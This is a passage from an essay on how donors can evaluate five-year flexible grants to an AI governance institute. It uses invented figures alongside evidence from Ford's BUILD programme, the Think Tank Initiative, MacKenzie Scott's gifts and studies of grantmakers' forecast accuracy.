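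Reserves are the one part of capacity that a donor can calculate from public accounts. The usual measure is liquid unrestricted net assets (LUNA), which is an organisation's assets minus its debts, excluding money that donors have tied to a purpose and assets it can't quickly sell. In *Less Is More*, Polanco and Snow (2018) divide LUNA by average monthly expenses to get a survival ratio, the number of months the organisation could keep going at its present size with no new income.

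Philanthropy New York's *Understanding Financial Health Using the IRS Form 990* shows which lines to use from the tax return that American charities file:

survival ratio = (unrestricted net assets − fixed assets + mortgages) ÷ (annual expenses ÷ 12)

The calculation adds mortgages back because the accounts have already deducted them as debts. Otherwise, it would deduct the same amount twice for a charity that owns a mortgaged building.

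Suppose the example institute has unrestricted net assets of $620,000, including $120,000 in computers and furniture, and no mortgage (all figures are invented). Its liquid unrestricted net assets (LUNA) are $500,000. It spends $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month, so its LUNA would cover two months of spending, a survival ratio of 2.0. Its bank balance of $1.4 million would cover 5.6 months, but $900,000 of that is project money that it can't use for anything else.

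Two months of reserves is low. The Wallace Foundation's *Financial Risk Self Assessment Tool* (2026) treats anything under three months as a warning sign. The Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative (cited in a Stanford Social Innovation Review article) suggests a similar minimum of 25% of the annual budget at the lowest point of the year. Many well-known charities would fall short of these minimums. Bridgespan (2017) found that 40% of nearly 300 large grantees of the biggest American foundations had less than three months of liquid unrestricted net assets (LUNA). The accounts covered 2009 to 2014, soon after a financial crisis, so the share may be lower in normal years.

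A director can raise the ratio for a day by delaying bills or a hire until the accounts close. Form 990 gives only the year-end balance, so a donor who wants to see the year's lowest point has to ask for monthly accounts. Polanco and Snow read a very high ratio as a sign that the organisation could afford to invest more in itself.

An organisation builds liquid unrestricted net assets (LUNA) only by ending the year with a surplus, so the form of the grant matters. If the example institute spends each project grant on its project, it can still have only two months of reserves after five successful years. Reaching four months would take another $500,000, about 4% of its spending over four years. General support can provide that money if the donor doesn't object to leaving some of the grant unspent.

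### Five years of figures

The table shows a baseline and five years of monitoring for the example institute under the general support grant. All the figures are invented.

| Indicator | Baseline | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff who left (of 5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Core jobs with a practised deputy (of 6) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average mark for three random papers (of 10) | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
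| Requests that officials began | 6 | 8 | 13 | 12 | 21 | 34 |
| Aides in the less friendly party who trust its work (of 10) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Procedures that passed a drill (of 5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Median days to a checked answer | 15 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Survival ratio at the lowest point (months) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| General support from other donors | $200,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $225,000 |

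The measures change very little in the first year, so a donor who stopped measuring then would conclude that the money had bought almost nothing. Some of the later changes are too small to interpret. With only three papers a year, the difference between 6.3 and 7.0 could be chance, and so could a change of one aide.

Year 5 looks like a decline in several rows. In this example, another donor's grant ended just after an AI accident had led to a bill in the legislature. The director used $225,000 of reserves to keep the whole team instead of dismissing a researcher in the middle of the debate. Requests rose from 21 to 34, and answers took two days longer. The survival ratio fell because the institute used its reserves as intended, and a donor needs a sentence beside the ratio explaining that. It would also help to know whether other institutes got more requests after the accident, since the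 increase may have had little to do with this one.

The last row is there because of a problem in Ford's evaluation of BUILD. In *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD*, Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues (2025) surveyed 110 grantees, interviewed 27, and checked the responses against financial statements and outside reports. But some grantees also had long, flexible grants from other funders, and the evaluators couldn't get systematic information about those grants, so they couldn't separate BUILD's effect from theirs. A yearly record of the other grants would have made this easier. It wouldn't have settled the question, because a table like this records change but doesn't include a comparable institute that went without the grant.

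NIRAS, the consultancy that ran the evaluation, planned for a baseline. Its *Familiarization Report* (2019) proposed case studies of "distance travelled", which return to the same organisations over several years. The report also advised Ford not to claim too much credit for changes in whole fields, over which the programme had only modest influence.

### Three ways to trace an outcome

Evaluators have several methods for working out an organisation's part in a change that had many causes. Contribution analysis starts from the organisation's own account of how it gets results. For the example institute, the account might run from a paper to a briefing, from the briefing to a legislator's interest, and from there to a clause in a bill. The evaluator then

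1. states the outcome and the question about its causes,
2. writes out each link in the account, with the assumptions behind it and the other things that could have produced the same result,
3. collects the evidence that already exists for each link,
4. writes a first version of the story and marks its weak points,
5. looks for new evidence on those points, and
6. revises the story, or drops it.

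The Think Tank Initiative used this approach in its second phase. Its evaluators considered the programme's grants and training alongside other influences on each think tank, including political openness, the local labour market and other funders' money. They had no comparison group. According to Taylor, the funders had discussed one earlier, but it would have meant studying rejected applicants, which they thought unrealistic. Because nobody had written the account down at the start of the first phase, the funders learned only when evaluators interviewed them that some expected better policy and others expected better-run think tanks.

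Outcome harvesting works backwards from changes that have already happened, which suits an institute whose plans changed along the way. First the donor and the evaluator agree on what they want to learn. The evaluator then searches reports and news for possible outcomes and drafts a few sentences on each, saying who changed, what they did differently, when, and how the institute contributed. The institute's staff correct the drafts and add cases. Next, the evaluator takes a selection to people outside the institute who know what happened and asks whether they agree. The evaluator looks for patterns only after this check, and then discusses with the donor what to do about them.

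A hurried donor will be tempted to skip the outside check. During the Think Tank Initiative's first phase, its evaluators collected 65 "stories of change" from people involved in its projects. Taylor found them extremely useful, but he notes that such stories can become publicity and that those meant as evidence need proper validation. A harvest also tends to miss failures, because people rarely write stories about bills that didn't change.

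Process tracing is narrower. The evaluator takes one outcome, lists the rival explanations, and works out what evidence each would have left if it were true. Some evidence serves as a "hoop test", meaning that the explanation is wrong if the evidence is missing, but finding it does little to confirm the explanation. "Smoking-gun" evidence strongly supports an explanation when found, though its absence proves little.

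### One amendment to an AI bill

Process tracing works best for a single amendment, because dated drafts and letters help establish the order of events. In this invented case, a state bill requires AI developers to report serious incidents "promptly". An amendment replaces that word with a 72-hour deadline and extends the duty to incidents that a company discovers in internal testing. The example institute had sent the committee a memo recommending both changes, and it now claims credit for the amendment.

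The evaluator treats the two changes separately and starts with internal testing. The rival explanations are that a coalition of civil rights groups asked for it, or that the committee's lawyer thought of it herself. Before seeing any documents, the evaluator gives the institute's claim a 30% chance. Each piece of evidence then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

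| Evidence | Chance if the memo was the source | Chance if it wasn't | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 30% |
| The memo arrived two weeks before the first draft of the amendment | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| The draft repeats an odd 14-word definition from the memo | 80% | 5% | 92% |

The date is a hoop test because a memo that arrived after the draft would have ruled out the claim, but many groups send memos in time and have no effect. The wording provides most of the evidence, though only because the evaluator has read the coalition's letters and found no such definition in them. If the coalition had used similar words, the 5% might be 40%, and the final probability would be 59%.

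The committee's lawyer tells the evaluator that the state's technology agency had asked for the 72-hour deadline in January, and the agency's letter confirms it. The institute's memo came in March, so the institute should stop claiming credit for the deadline. It can still fairly say that it contributed the definition.

The percentages are judgements, and another evaluator would choose somewhat different ones, but writing them down at least shows where two people disagree. The percentages don't show whether the bill would have covered internal testing anyway, perhaps through a later amendment. The evaluator can ask the lawyer what she would have drafted without the memo, and treat her answer with some caution.

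### Judging the advocates

All this effort went into one clause, and most policy work produces no clause to examine. Teles and Schmitt think that donors who try to evaluate advocacy project by project are mostly wasting their time. They compare two American campaigns of the 2000s, one for health care reform and one to cap carbon emissions. Both had more than a decade of work behind them, large budgets, research and broad coalitions. Health care reform became law in 2010 while the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor, and Teles and Schmitt say the difference may have been mainly luck.

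Copying a tactic that has worked doesn't help much, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everybody did it. Interim goals can also be misleading signs of progress, since a small early law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or alert the other side. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares advocacy to playing Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and wanting the gun to go off. Advocates can make sure there is a bullet, but they can't control when its chamber comes round.

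In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt recommend that donors spread their money over many bets, judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, and evaluate the advocates rather than the advocacy. That means assessing an organisation's "strategic capacity", which is its ability to notice political shifts early, understand its opponents, keep talented people and change tactics when the old ones fail. Evaluators need to follow the politics closely and weigh information from sources they only partly trust, as a foreign intelligence analyst does. Teles and Schmitt say that staff at many conservative foundations spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote.

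One of their examples of a funder that backs organisations in this way is the Walton Family Foundation. The foundation's own evaluators, Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, disagreed with them in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, arguing that ordinary evaluation works perfectly well for advocacy. Walton asks each grantee to say beforehand who will do what, by when, how much will change and what evidence will show it. Grantees can amend these targets through a formal process.

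Holley and his co-authors' main case is the New Teacher Project, which Walton funded to publish reports on teacher quality. The agreed outcomes for the second report were media coverage and downloads. The American education secretary also publicly cited both reports. These facts are verifiable, as Holley and his co-authors say, but they are all about attention, and none shows that a state changed how it evaluates teachers. Teles told Firetail that he sees downloads as a typical vanity metric, but added that he was not "a complete measurement nihilist" and would want to know what an organisation measures for its own use.

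Walton's five questions seem better suited to capacity than to influence. The example institute can promise to have deputies for five core jobs by year 5 and will know whether it has, but it can't sensibly promise an amendment. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a middle position, a framework that rates a campaign on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, to aid expert judgement.

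An obvious weakness of Teles and Schmitt's advice is that nobody can check the evaluator's judgement. They assert that trusting staff judgement has repeatedly succeeded for conservative foundations, but they offer no comparison with foundations that worked differently. An evaluator who relies on networks may also favour people already in them.

### The dispute over scoring rubrics

AI funders already rely on judgement, as Teles and Schmitt recommend. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a July 2026 post on AI safety funding, includes questions about how competent applicants are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that this reliance on judgement had gone badly wrong. He also had a grievance, because he ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was closing for lack of money after the main AI safety funders had turned it down.

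Green-Lowe wrote that malaria charities can see whether malaria falls, and their funders gradually learn which grants work. Funders of AI governance get very little feedback of that kind. Grantmakers who can't learn from results choose what feels familiar, and since most of them come from research, they fund research. He estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He thought the grantmaking process had no way to catch such a bias, though he didn't think grantmakers were acting in bad faith.

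His remedy was a written rubric, a list of criteria with points for each and a description of what earns them. He had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services in about 30 counties on the American west coast. A programme there could get up to eight points for providing the apartments it had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that had no numerical measure, and everyone could see the results. A grantmaker could still overrule the score but would have to explain why. He estimated the cost at roughly half a percent of what a large funder gives away.

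AI funders did have some of this. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had published six considerations for governance grants, including track record and strategic judgement, and said it weighed them as a whole. In its rejection letter, it expressed doubts about the Center's political skills but didn't say how it had assessed them. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants within effective altruism, scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. But each score was a single overall impression, so it couldn't reveal a bias towards research.

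Several grantmakers answered Green-Lowe. One feared that groups would chase points, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe suggested scoring the quality of meetings too. That works for shelters, where an inspector can look at the beds, but outsiders can't see how good a meeting with a senator's aide was. A second grantmaker doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said that his own fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Green-Lowe could point to several foundations with published rubrics, though that doesn't show that they choose better grants. A third had once liked the idea of estimating how much each grant reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right, which left qualitative best guesses.

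In the comments, one reader rejected Green-Lowe's claim that AI governance grants were impossible to assess, since a funder can follow an advocacy campaign in detail. Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely. He suggested counting events that draw politicians, favourable press mentions, endorsements in congressional press releases and edits to bills, with some weight for importance. The concession weakens his explanation of how funders went wrong, but it makes his remedy more practical. Another reader noted how many separate funders had passed over the Center and doubted that reluctance to fund political advocacy explained it. The Long-Term Future Fund had also struggled for years to hire enough grantmakers, and Green-Lowe suggested recruiting them from mainstream foundations and leaving the technical questions to part-time advisers.

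Neither side had evidence that its way of choosing grants leads to better ones. A funder could test part of the question fairly cheaply by having two grantmakers separately score the same 30 applications, first on overall impression and then with a rubric. If the two grantmakers agree with each other no more often when they use the rubric, it adds little. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, but it matters because an institute can't plan very far ahead if its grant depends on who reads its application.

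### Grantmakers' forecasts

A forecast has some of the advantages of a rubric, since a grantmaker must write down what they expect and can later check whether it happened. Open Philanthropy's staff had made such forecasts for years. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported on 2,850 forecasts across all its causes, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. Many concerned capacity, such as a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts within three months and senior staff within nine.

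Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each forecast, it takes the gap between the stated probability (p) and what happened (y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no), squares it, and averages the results:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, which is only slightly better than guessing and close to the 0.21 that untrained volunteers achieved in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study.

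The grantmakers' forecasts were quite well calibrated, meaning that things staff called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. But their resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate what will happen from what won't, was low, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who put half of all events at 69% and the other half at 31% would have about the same resolution. Resolution may have been low partly because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

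The best-known finding is that they were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. They made just eight forecasts with more than 90% confidence, and only slightly more than half came true, so presumably five. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because a forecaster who is right 95% of the time would miss three or more out of eight less than 1% of the time.

Forecasts over longer periods were no less accurate than short ones. This is only limited reassurance for a donor considering a five-year grant, because staff chose what to forecast and may have avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard to predict. Only 13% of the forecasts had horizons of four years or more. Forecasters also usually scored their own forecasts, and another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, so the true accuracy could be somewhat worse.

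GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found a similar pattern in 198 resolved forecasts, out of 660 that its staff had made between 2021 and 2023, mostly about global health. Events that staff rated above 50% happened slightly less often than they expected, and events they rated below 50% happened slightly more often. Staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. If health programmes with measurable results run late, an AI policy institute probably will too, so a donor could reasonably add some months to any timeline the example institute's director promises.

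### Looking back at old grants

A funder can also check later what became of its grantees. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the grants were paid.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
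| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If every grant in the bottom row also succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere described a success rate of 30 to 40% as a little disappointing but possibly about right for a fund that takes risky bets. Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better.

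Sempere did the review quickly and mostly alone, using internet searches. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and kept most of the individual verdicts private to spare the grantees. Many of the grants were speculative and went to individuals, so we can infer little from the success rate about an institute with 12 staff. The bottom row is more relevant, since it holds 36% of the money. Sempere first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of these cases, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A policy institute does much of its best work in private briefings and marked-up drafts, so it would be at least as hard to judge from outside unless it kept dated records and let the donor see them.

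## What long flexible grants achieved in other fields

A donor who wants to know how well five years of general support would work at the example institute can start with the base rate, which is how often similar grants have worked elsewhere. This figure doesn't depend on how persuasive the institute's director is, and the donor can adjust it for whatever is unusual about AI governance. Evaluators have looked closely at three large programmes: the Ford Foundation's BUILD grants, the Think Tank Initiative and MacKenzie Scott's gifts. Most recipients say the money made them stronger, but it is much harder to find out whether they would have become stronger anyway, or what they changed in the world as a result.

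### Ford's BUILD grants

The Ford Foundation says its trustees set aside $2 billion over 12 years for BUILD's five-year flexible grants. Each grantee chose how to use the part reserved for strengthening the organisation. Root (2025) explains in *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't* that nobody could apply. Ford's programme teams picked the recipients from organisations they already funded.

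Dwyer-Voss and colleagues studied the 289 social justice organisations whose grants began between 2016 and 2019. The organisations' median budget was $2.3 million a year, fairly close to the example institute's $3 million, and BUILD typically supplied 18% of it. Of the 289 grantees, 110 (38%) completed the survey, and the evaluators also held 27 interviews and four focus groups. The table compares the 2024 answers with those from earlier surveys.

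| What grantees reported | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUILD contributed to their impact "to a large extent" | no figure | 70% | 83% |
| They were more financially resilient than before BUILD | no figure | 76% | 85% |
| BUILD helped them win new funding | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| BUILD helped persuade other funders to give longer or more flexible grants | 31% | 53% | 54% |
| BUILD did no harm to their finances | no figure | 50% | 15% |
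| Uncertainty about future BUILD money disrupted their planning | no figure | 25% | 38% |
| They could not sustain the growth that BUILD paid for | no figure | 16% | 30% |

Dwyer-Voss and colleagues take the rise from 70% to 83% as a sign that impact needs time. Differences between grantees support this reading, since 85% of those whose grants began in 2016 credited BUILD with a large contribution, compared with 74% of those who started in 2019. Some of the grantees' stories support it too. In 2021, the main progress that the Initiative for Strategic Litigation in Africa, a feminist legal group based in South Africa, could report was training its first set of lawyers. By 2024 it had identified 42 cases to pursue in five countries, and its lawyers had won a settlement for a woman who was harassed on public transport.

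The reserves that BUILD paid for also helped in a crisis. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, an American civil rights group, told the evaluators that a dependable grant and a reserve fund let it keep all its staff through the first months of the Covid pandemic. Donations didn't pick up again until the summer of 2020. An AI policy institute might need the same protection if another donor left just as a bill reached the legislature.

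Among American grantees, 74% reported a large contribution, compared with 91% of those in Africa, Asia and Latin America. American grantees were also less likely to answer the survey. If they had answered in proportion to their numbers, the overall figure would have been about 81% instead of 83%. The evaluators attribute the regional gap to flexible money being scarcer outside the United States, which makes a BUILD grant harder to replace.

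### What the grants cost

In 2024, 85% of grantees said they were more financially resilient than before BUILD, but 85% reported at least one way BUILD had hurt their finances, so at least 70% must have said both.

The approaching end of the grant helps explain these answers. A grantee can have better accounts and more staff than it had in 2016 and still not know how it will pay those staff next year. Early in 2024, 56% of the organisations that had started in 2019 hadn't heard what would follow their grants, which were about to run out. Some grantees began to cut back as early as the third year because they couldn't count on a renewal. When that happens, the donor gets the benefits of a long planning period for only two or three years of a five-year grant.

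Growth makes the problem worse. Suppose the example institute spends half of its $2 million a year on four extra researchers at $250,000 each (invented figures). In the sixth year it has to raise $1 million elsewhere or let them go. A director who spent the same money on deputies for existing jobs, better accounts and reserves would have fewer results to show during the grant but less money to raise afterwards.

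BUILD's big grants seem to have rarely driven other donors away, another effect that many donors worry about. Only 4% of grantees said funders had cited the grant as a reason not to give, although 13% said elsewhere in the survey that other funders were pulling back because BUILD grantees seemed to have enough money. Perhaps some funders left without giving a reason. Far more grantees thought BUILD had helped them raise money.

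### Reserves at 22 organisations

Financial accounts are better evidence than opinions, but Dwyer-Voss and colleagues could get usable accounts for only 22 grantees. Liquid unrestricted net assets were higher than before BUILD at 17 of these grantees and lower at five. Their main text gives a median gain of 3.7 months in the survival ratio (how long reserves would last with no new income) over a five-year grant.

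An appendix shows that this number is a projection. The median organisation gained 0.73 months a year, and the evaluators multiplied that by five. The median gain they observed, over periods of up to six years, was 0.9 months. These two medians don't fit together well, because every organisation's accounts covered at least two years of change, and 0.73 months a year would normally add up to about 1.5 months over two years. The average gain was four months, so a few organisations must have built up large reserves while many gained little.

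BUILD can't account for all of the increase either. Where reserves grew, the average increase was 2.1 times the size of the BUILD grant, so more than half of the new money must have come from elsewhere. The evaluators don't know what else contributed. If the example institute, which starts with two months of reserves, gained the observed median of 0.9 months, it would have 2.9 months, still less than the three that the Wallace Foundation treats as a minimum.

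### How far to trust the BUILD results

Nearly all the evidence on impact comes from the grantees, who had reason to please Ford. Flattery probably doesn't fully explain their positive reports, though. Grantees still waiting to hear about further money had the most to gain from flattering Ford, but only 77% of them reported a large contribution, compared with 91% of those who already had a second BUILD grant.

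That gap is weak evidence that a second grant adds to impact, because it rests on very few organisations. Three of the 32 with a second grant did not report a large contribution, compared with six of the 26 still waiting. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues also point out that Ford's staff may have renewed the grants of organisations that were already doing well. This would be selection bias, where the difference comes from how the organisations were chosen rather than from the second grant. Ford's staff kept no clear record of why they renewed some grants and not others, so the evaluators couldn't correct for it.

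The same problem affects the first grants, because Ford's staff presumably gave them to organisations they thought promising. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues write that the programme had no control group and could not have had one. A randomised trial would have been difficult, but comparing BUILD grantees' staff turnover and reserves with those of Ford's ordinary project grantees would have been imperfect but informative.

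Ford also ended the evaluation after one of the two planned rounds of data collection, on the grounds that the findings were already clear and the foundation was about to change leaders. A second round could have followed organisations after their money ran out. Only five survey respondents knew that they would get nothing more from Ford, too few to analyse. Ford nevertheless lists among its lessons that some organisations without a second grant lost some of their resilience, and that they lost more if they received no further funding. This is plausible, and some interviews support it, but nobody has measured how large the loss was or how long it took.

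### Why Ford ended the programme

In November 2025 Ford announced that it would discontinue BUILD, giving reasons that had little to do with the programme's results. Root reports that Darren Walker, the departing president who had created BUILD, wanted to leave his successor, Heather Gerken, a clean slate. Ford also told Root that more than 80% of its grants were now flexible and multi-year, and that it had always meant to spread BUILD's approach across the foundation. It promised to pay the remaining $130 million it had committed through 2026.

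If the 80% figure holds up, the end of BUILD may be a sign of success. But former grantees still have to work out whom to ask for money and on what terms. Amber Hamilton, who has run several American nonprofits, told Root that when Ford rethinks its model, the decision "lands on a nonprofit's balance sheet", where other funders read it as risk. Ford honoured its grants, so her complaint is about the renewals organisations had hoped for. A new president at any foundation can change plans for renewals, however good the programme.

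### The Think Tank Initiative

The Think Tank Initiative is a closer parallel because its grantees were policy institutes. Canada's International Development Research Centre ran it from 2009 to 2019 with money from six funders, including the Gates and Hewlett foundations. *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI) Phase Two, 2014-2019* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019) puts the budget at well over 200 million Canadian dollars and counts 43 institutes in 20 countries. Each institute received between C$500,000 and almost C$2.5 million, mainly as core funding (general support). Even the largest amount is far below the $10 million in the invented example.

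The funders began with only a brief paragraph on their theory of change (how the money was supposed to lead to results). Taylor, who managed the programme in its second phase, says this affected how they divided their support among activities.

The funders weakened the evidence on what the grants achieved by deciding not to study unsuccessful applicants. The initiative had chosen its institutes by open competition, so unlike Ford it had a list of rejected applicants. Although these institutes had little reason to answer long questionnaires, a researcher could have used public records to track their staff numbers, publications and survival at fairly low cost, and compared those that narrowly missed a grant with those that narrowly won one.

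Without such a comparison, Christoplos and colleagues sorted the institutes by how they had changed.

| Pattern | What happened over the decade | What core funding mainly paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | The institute became a very different organisation, with more staff, funders and research | Enough researchers to widen its work |
| Accelerated growth | An already strong institute gained weight in policy debates | Better communications and contact with policymakers |
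| Consolidation | Its position became secure, with little visible change | Reserves, buildings and basic systems |
| Survival | It was still struggling at the end | A minimum of staff and credible research |

The evaluators could classify 40 of the 43 institutes. About half had transformed themselves or grown faster, a third had consolidated, and roughly a sixth had only survived. Those that transformed were often new organisations or old ones that had nearly collapsed. Christoplos and colleagues think that nobody could have predicted the failures at the start, and that institutes without an established role in policy needed the full ten years.

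A donor might conclude from this that a grant has a one in two chance of producing a big improvement. That is probably too high, because some of the institutes would have grown without the grants. However, the grants may also have kept some institutes in the bottom row from closing, which doesn't show up as growth.

The evaluators thought the core funding helped most, followed by steady advice from the programme's regional officers. Training courses helped much less, and several directors couldn't remember, when asked, whether they had sent anyone. The programme also encouraged its Latin American institutes to build a training network, which was largely inactive by 2018. Southern Voice, a network that grantees formed on their own, was still active in 2022, according to Taylor.

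### Did the institutes influence policy?

Christoplos and colleagues judged the programme highly effective at creating the conditions for policy influence and moderately effective at improving research quality and financial sustainability. They rated about half of the publications they assessed as good or better and the rest as acceptable. They could rarely attribute a policy change to the grants.

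The evaluators did have one outside check, because the programme had surveyed officials and other policy figures three times about the quality and usefulness of the institutes' work. For the 13 institutes they studied most closely, the surveys showed no overall agreement with the evaluators' view of how the institutes had changed. Christoplos and colleagues suggest that officials were judging old work, or were judging it by their own needs. Both explanations are reasonable, but they leave the evaluation relying heavily on what the institutes thought of themselves, with no survey evidence that their reputations had improved.

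The agreement between this evaluation and the BUILD evaluation is also weaker support than it seems, because the consultancy NIRAS carried out both, using similar methods and relying mostly on evidence from grantees.

### When the core funding ended

The evaluators held their last interviews between July and October 2018, while the programme was winding down, so they mostly recorded what directors expected. Some institutes were already going back to short consultancy contracts and keeping fewer permanent senior staff. Most directors thought their institutes would keep their new habits of checking research and talking to policymakers. The evaluators were less sure, because those habits depended on senior people whom the institutes might no longer be able to pay.

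The International Development Research Centre rated the financial risk of each of the 43 institutes over ten years. By the end, four had moved to a lower level of risk, four had moved to a higher one, and 35 were at the level where they started. Christoplos and colleagues think this may count as a success, since most institutes had grown and other funders were cutting back. That may be right, but the result gives little support to donors who expect a long grant to make an institute independent of donors.

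The Institute of Policy Studies in Sri Lanka already had an endowment and left it untouched for a decade while it received the programme's money. By the end, the endowment could cover all the institute's core costs. Another grantee told the evaluators that it would have had an endowment too if it had started building one when the programme began. The regional officers had warned grantees for years that the funding would end, but many grantees found the warnings of limited use without more help to prepare.

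### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon, goes further than Ford by setting no deadline for spending the money. Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues report in *Breaking the Mold* (2025) that she had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations in five years. The median gift in their survey was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. The median grant from the larger foundations in the researchers' records was $123,000.

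The study by Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, the last of three yearly studies by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, comes closest to a fair test. They surveyed 813 recipients. Separately, they examined tax filings from about 1,000 organisations that had received a gift from Scott and more than 1,600 that had not, matching the two groups on budget, field of work and sources of income. The Center reports greater financial strength, documented programme results and less burnout among leaders. The harms that other funders had predicted did not appear.

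The matching leaves out the qualities that Scott's advisers were looking for. They chose organisations with stable finances, several years of good results and experienced leaders. A similar charity with the same budget but weaker management would probably have done worse over the next few years with or without a gift. The researchers also tracked recipients by the number of years since their gift but tracked the others by calendar year, from 2020 to 2023, so the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently. (The Center for Effective Philanthropy has itself received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the research.)

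The data on Scott's gifts may also be too early to show financial harm. Fortune (2025) describes the feared harms as not having come to pass, "at least not yet", and the researchers collected their data one to four years after the gifts. Half of BUILD grantees reported no financial harm two to five years into their grants, but three years later only 15% did. Scott's recipients could follow the same path as their money runs out, though they had less reason to budget for a renewal because nobody led them to expect one.

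### The conservative legal movement

Advocates of patient giving often cite the success of the American conservative legal movement, which no evaluator planned to study. For decades from the 1970s, conservative foundations, notably the John M. Olin Foundation, paid for university programmes in law and economics and seminars for judges. They also backed the Federalist Society, a network that conservative law students founded in 1982. People from these institutions became professors, officials and judges. In 2022, forty years after the society's founding, five Supreme Court justices with ties to it cast all the votes to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights.

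People tell this story because it ended in victory. Suppose donors had supported 50 legal institutions for twenty years each, and three had gone on to change the courts (the figures are invented). A history of those three would describe patient donors every time, and a reader might conclude that patience works, though it worked in only 6% of cases. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) records some of the failures that such a history would leave out. In the 1970s, conservative donors and businesses paid for a group of law firms that achieved rather little.

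Luck also mattered, since three of the five justices joined the court between 2017 and 2020, after an election, a retirement and two deaths. Even without the Federalist Society, a Republican president would probably have appointed conservatives, although perhaps less reliable ones.

The evidence for the judges' seminars is stronger. *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, compares federal judges' decisions before and after they attended. After attending, the judges used more economic language and ruled against regulators more often. This supports the claim that training can change what officials do, but it doesn't show how often a donor who picks an institution in advance will see it succeed as the Federalist Society did.

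### What carries over to AI governance

One in two seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the example institute will be clearly stronger after five years. The Think Tank Initiative reached about that rate over ten years with much smaller grants. BUILD's 83% is less useful here, because a grantee could credit BUILD with a large contribution without having changed much. The chance that the institute becomes stronger because of the grant has to be lower than one in two, but nobody has the comparison that would show how much lower.

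The size of the invented grant takes it outside most of this experience.

| Grant | Typical budget of recipient | Whole grant as a share of one year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| BUILD | $2.3M | about 90% |
| Scott's gifts | $7M | 77% |
| Example institute (invented) | $3M | 333% |

BUILD grantees that relied on Ford for more than 30% of their budget were the most positive, with 97% reporting a large contribution. The example institute would rely on its donor for 67% of its budget. It could do more with the money than a typical BUILD grantee, but would find that money much harder to replace.

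Some findings should transfer fairly well to AI governance because they concern how small organisations work rather than their subject. Training courses will probably add little unless the institute asks for them, and results are likely to be modest in the first two years. Given the gap between American and other BUILD grantees, long, flexible grants probably make more difference to European AI policy groups, some of which can offer staff only short contracts, than to an American institute that could get similar terms from Coefficient Giving.

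The staffing results may overstate what similar grants would achieve in AI. Policy institutes in the Think Tank Initiative lost senior people to consultancies and international organisations. An AI institute also has to compete with AI companies, which can pay far more than a policy researcher's salary, so money for retention may buy less than it did in Colombo or Quito. New AI institutes lack the long records that Ford's staff and Scott's advisers could check. This makes them more like the initiative's start-ups, which were among its biggest successes and its riskiest grants.

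A donor who expects transformative AI within five years also can't wait as long for an institute to mature as earlier funders did. Ten years was about the right length of support for transforming a weak think tank, and the conservative foundations waited for decades. Such a donor has more reason to choose an institute that is already good. The initiative's strong institutes used their money to improve communications and widen their contacts, which probably takes less time than building a research staff from nothing.

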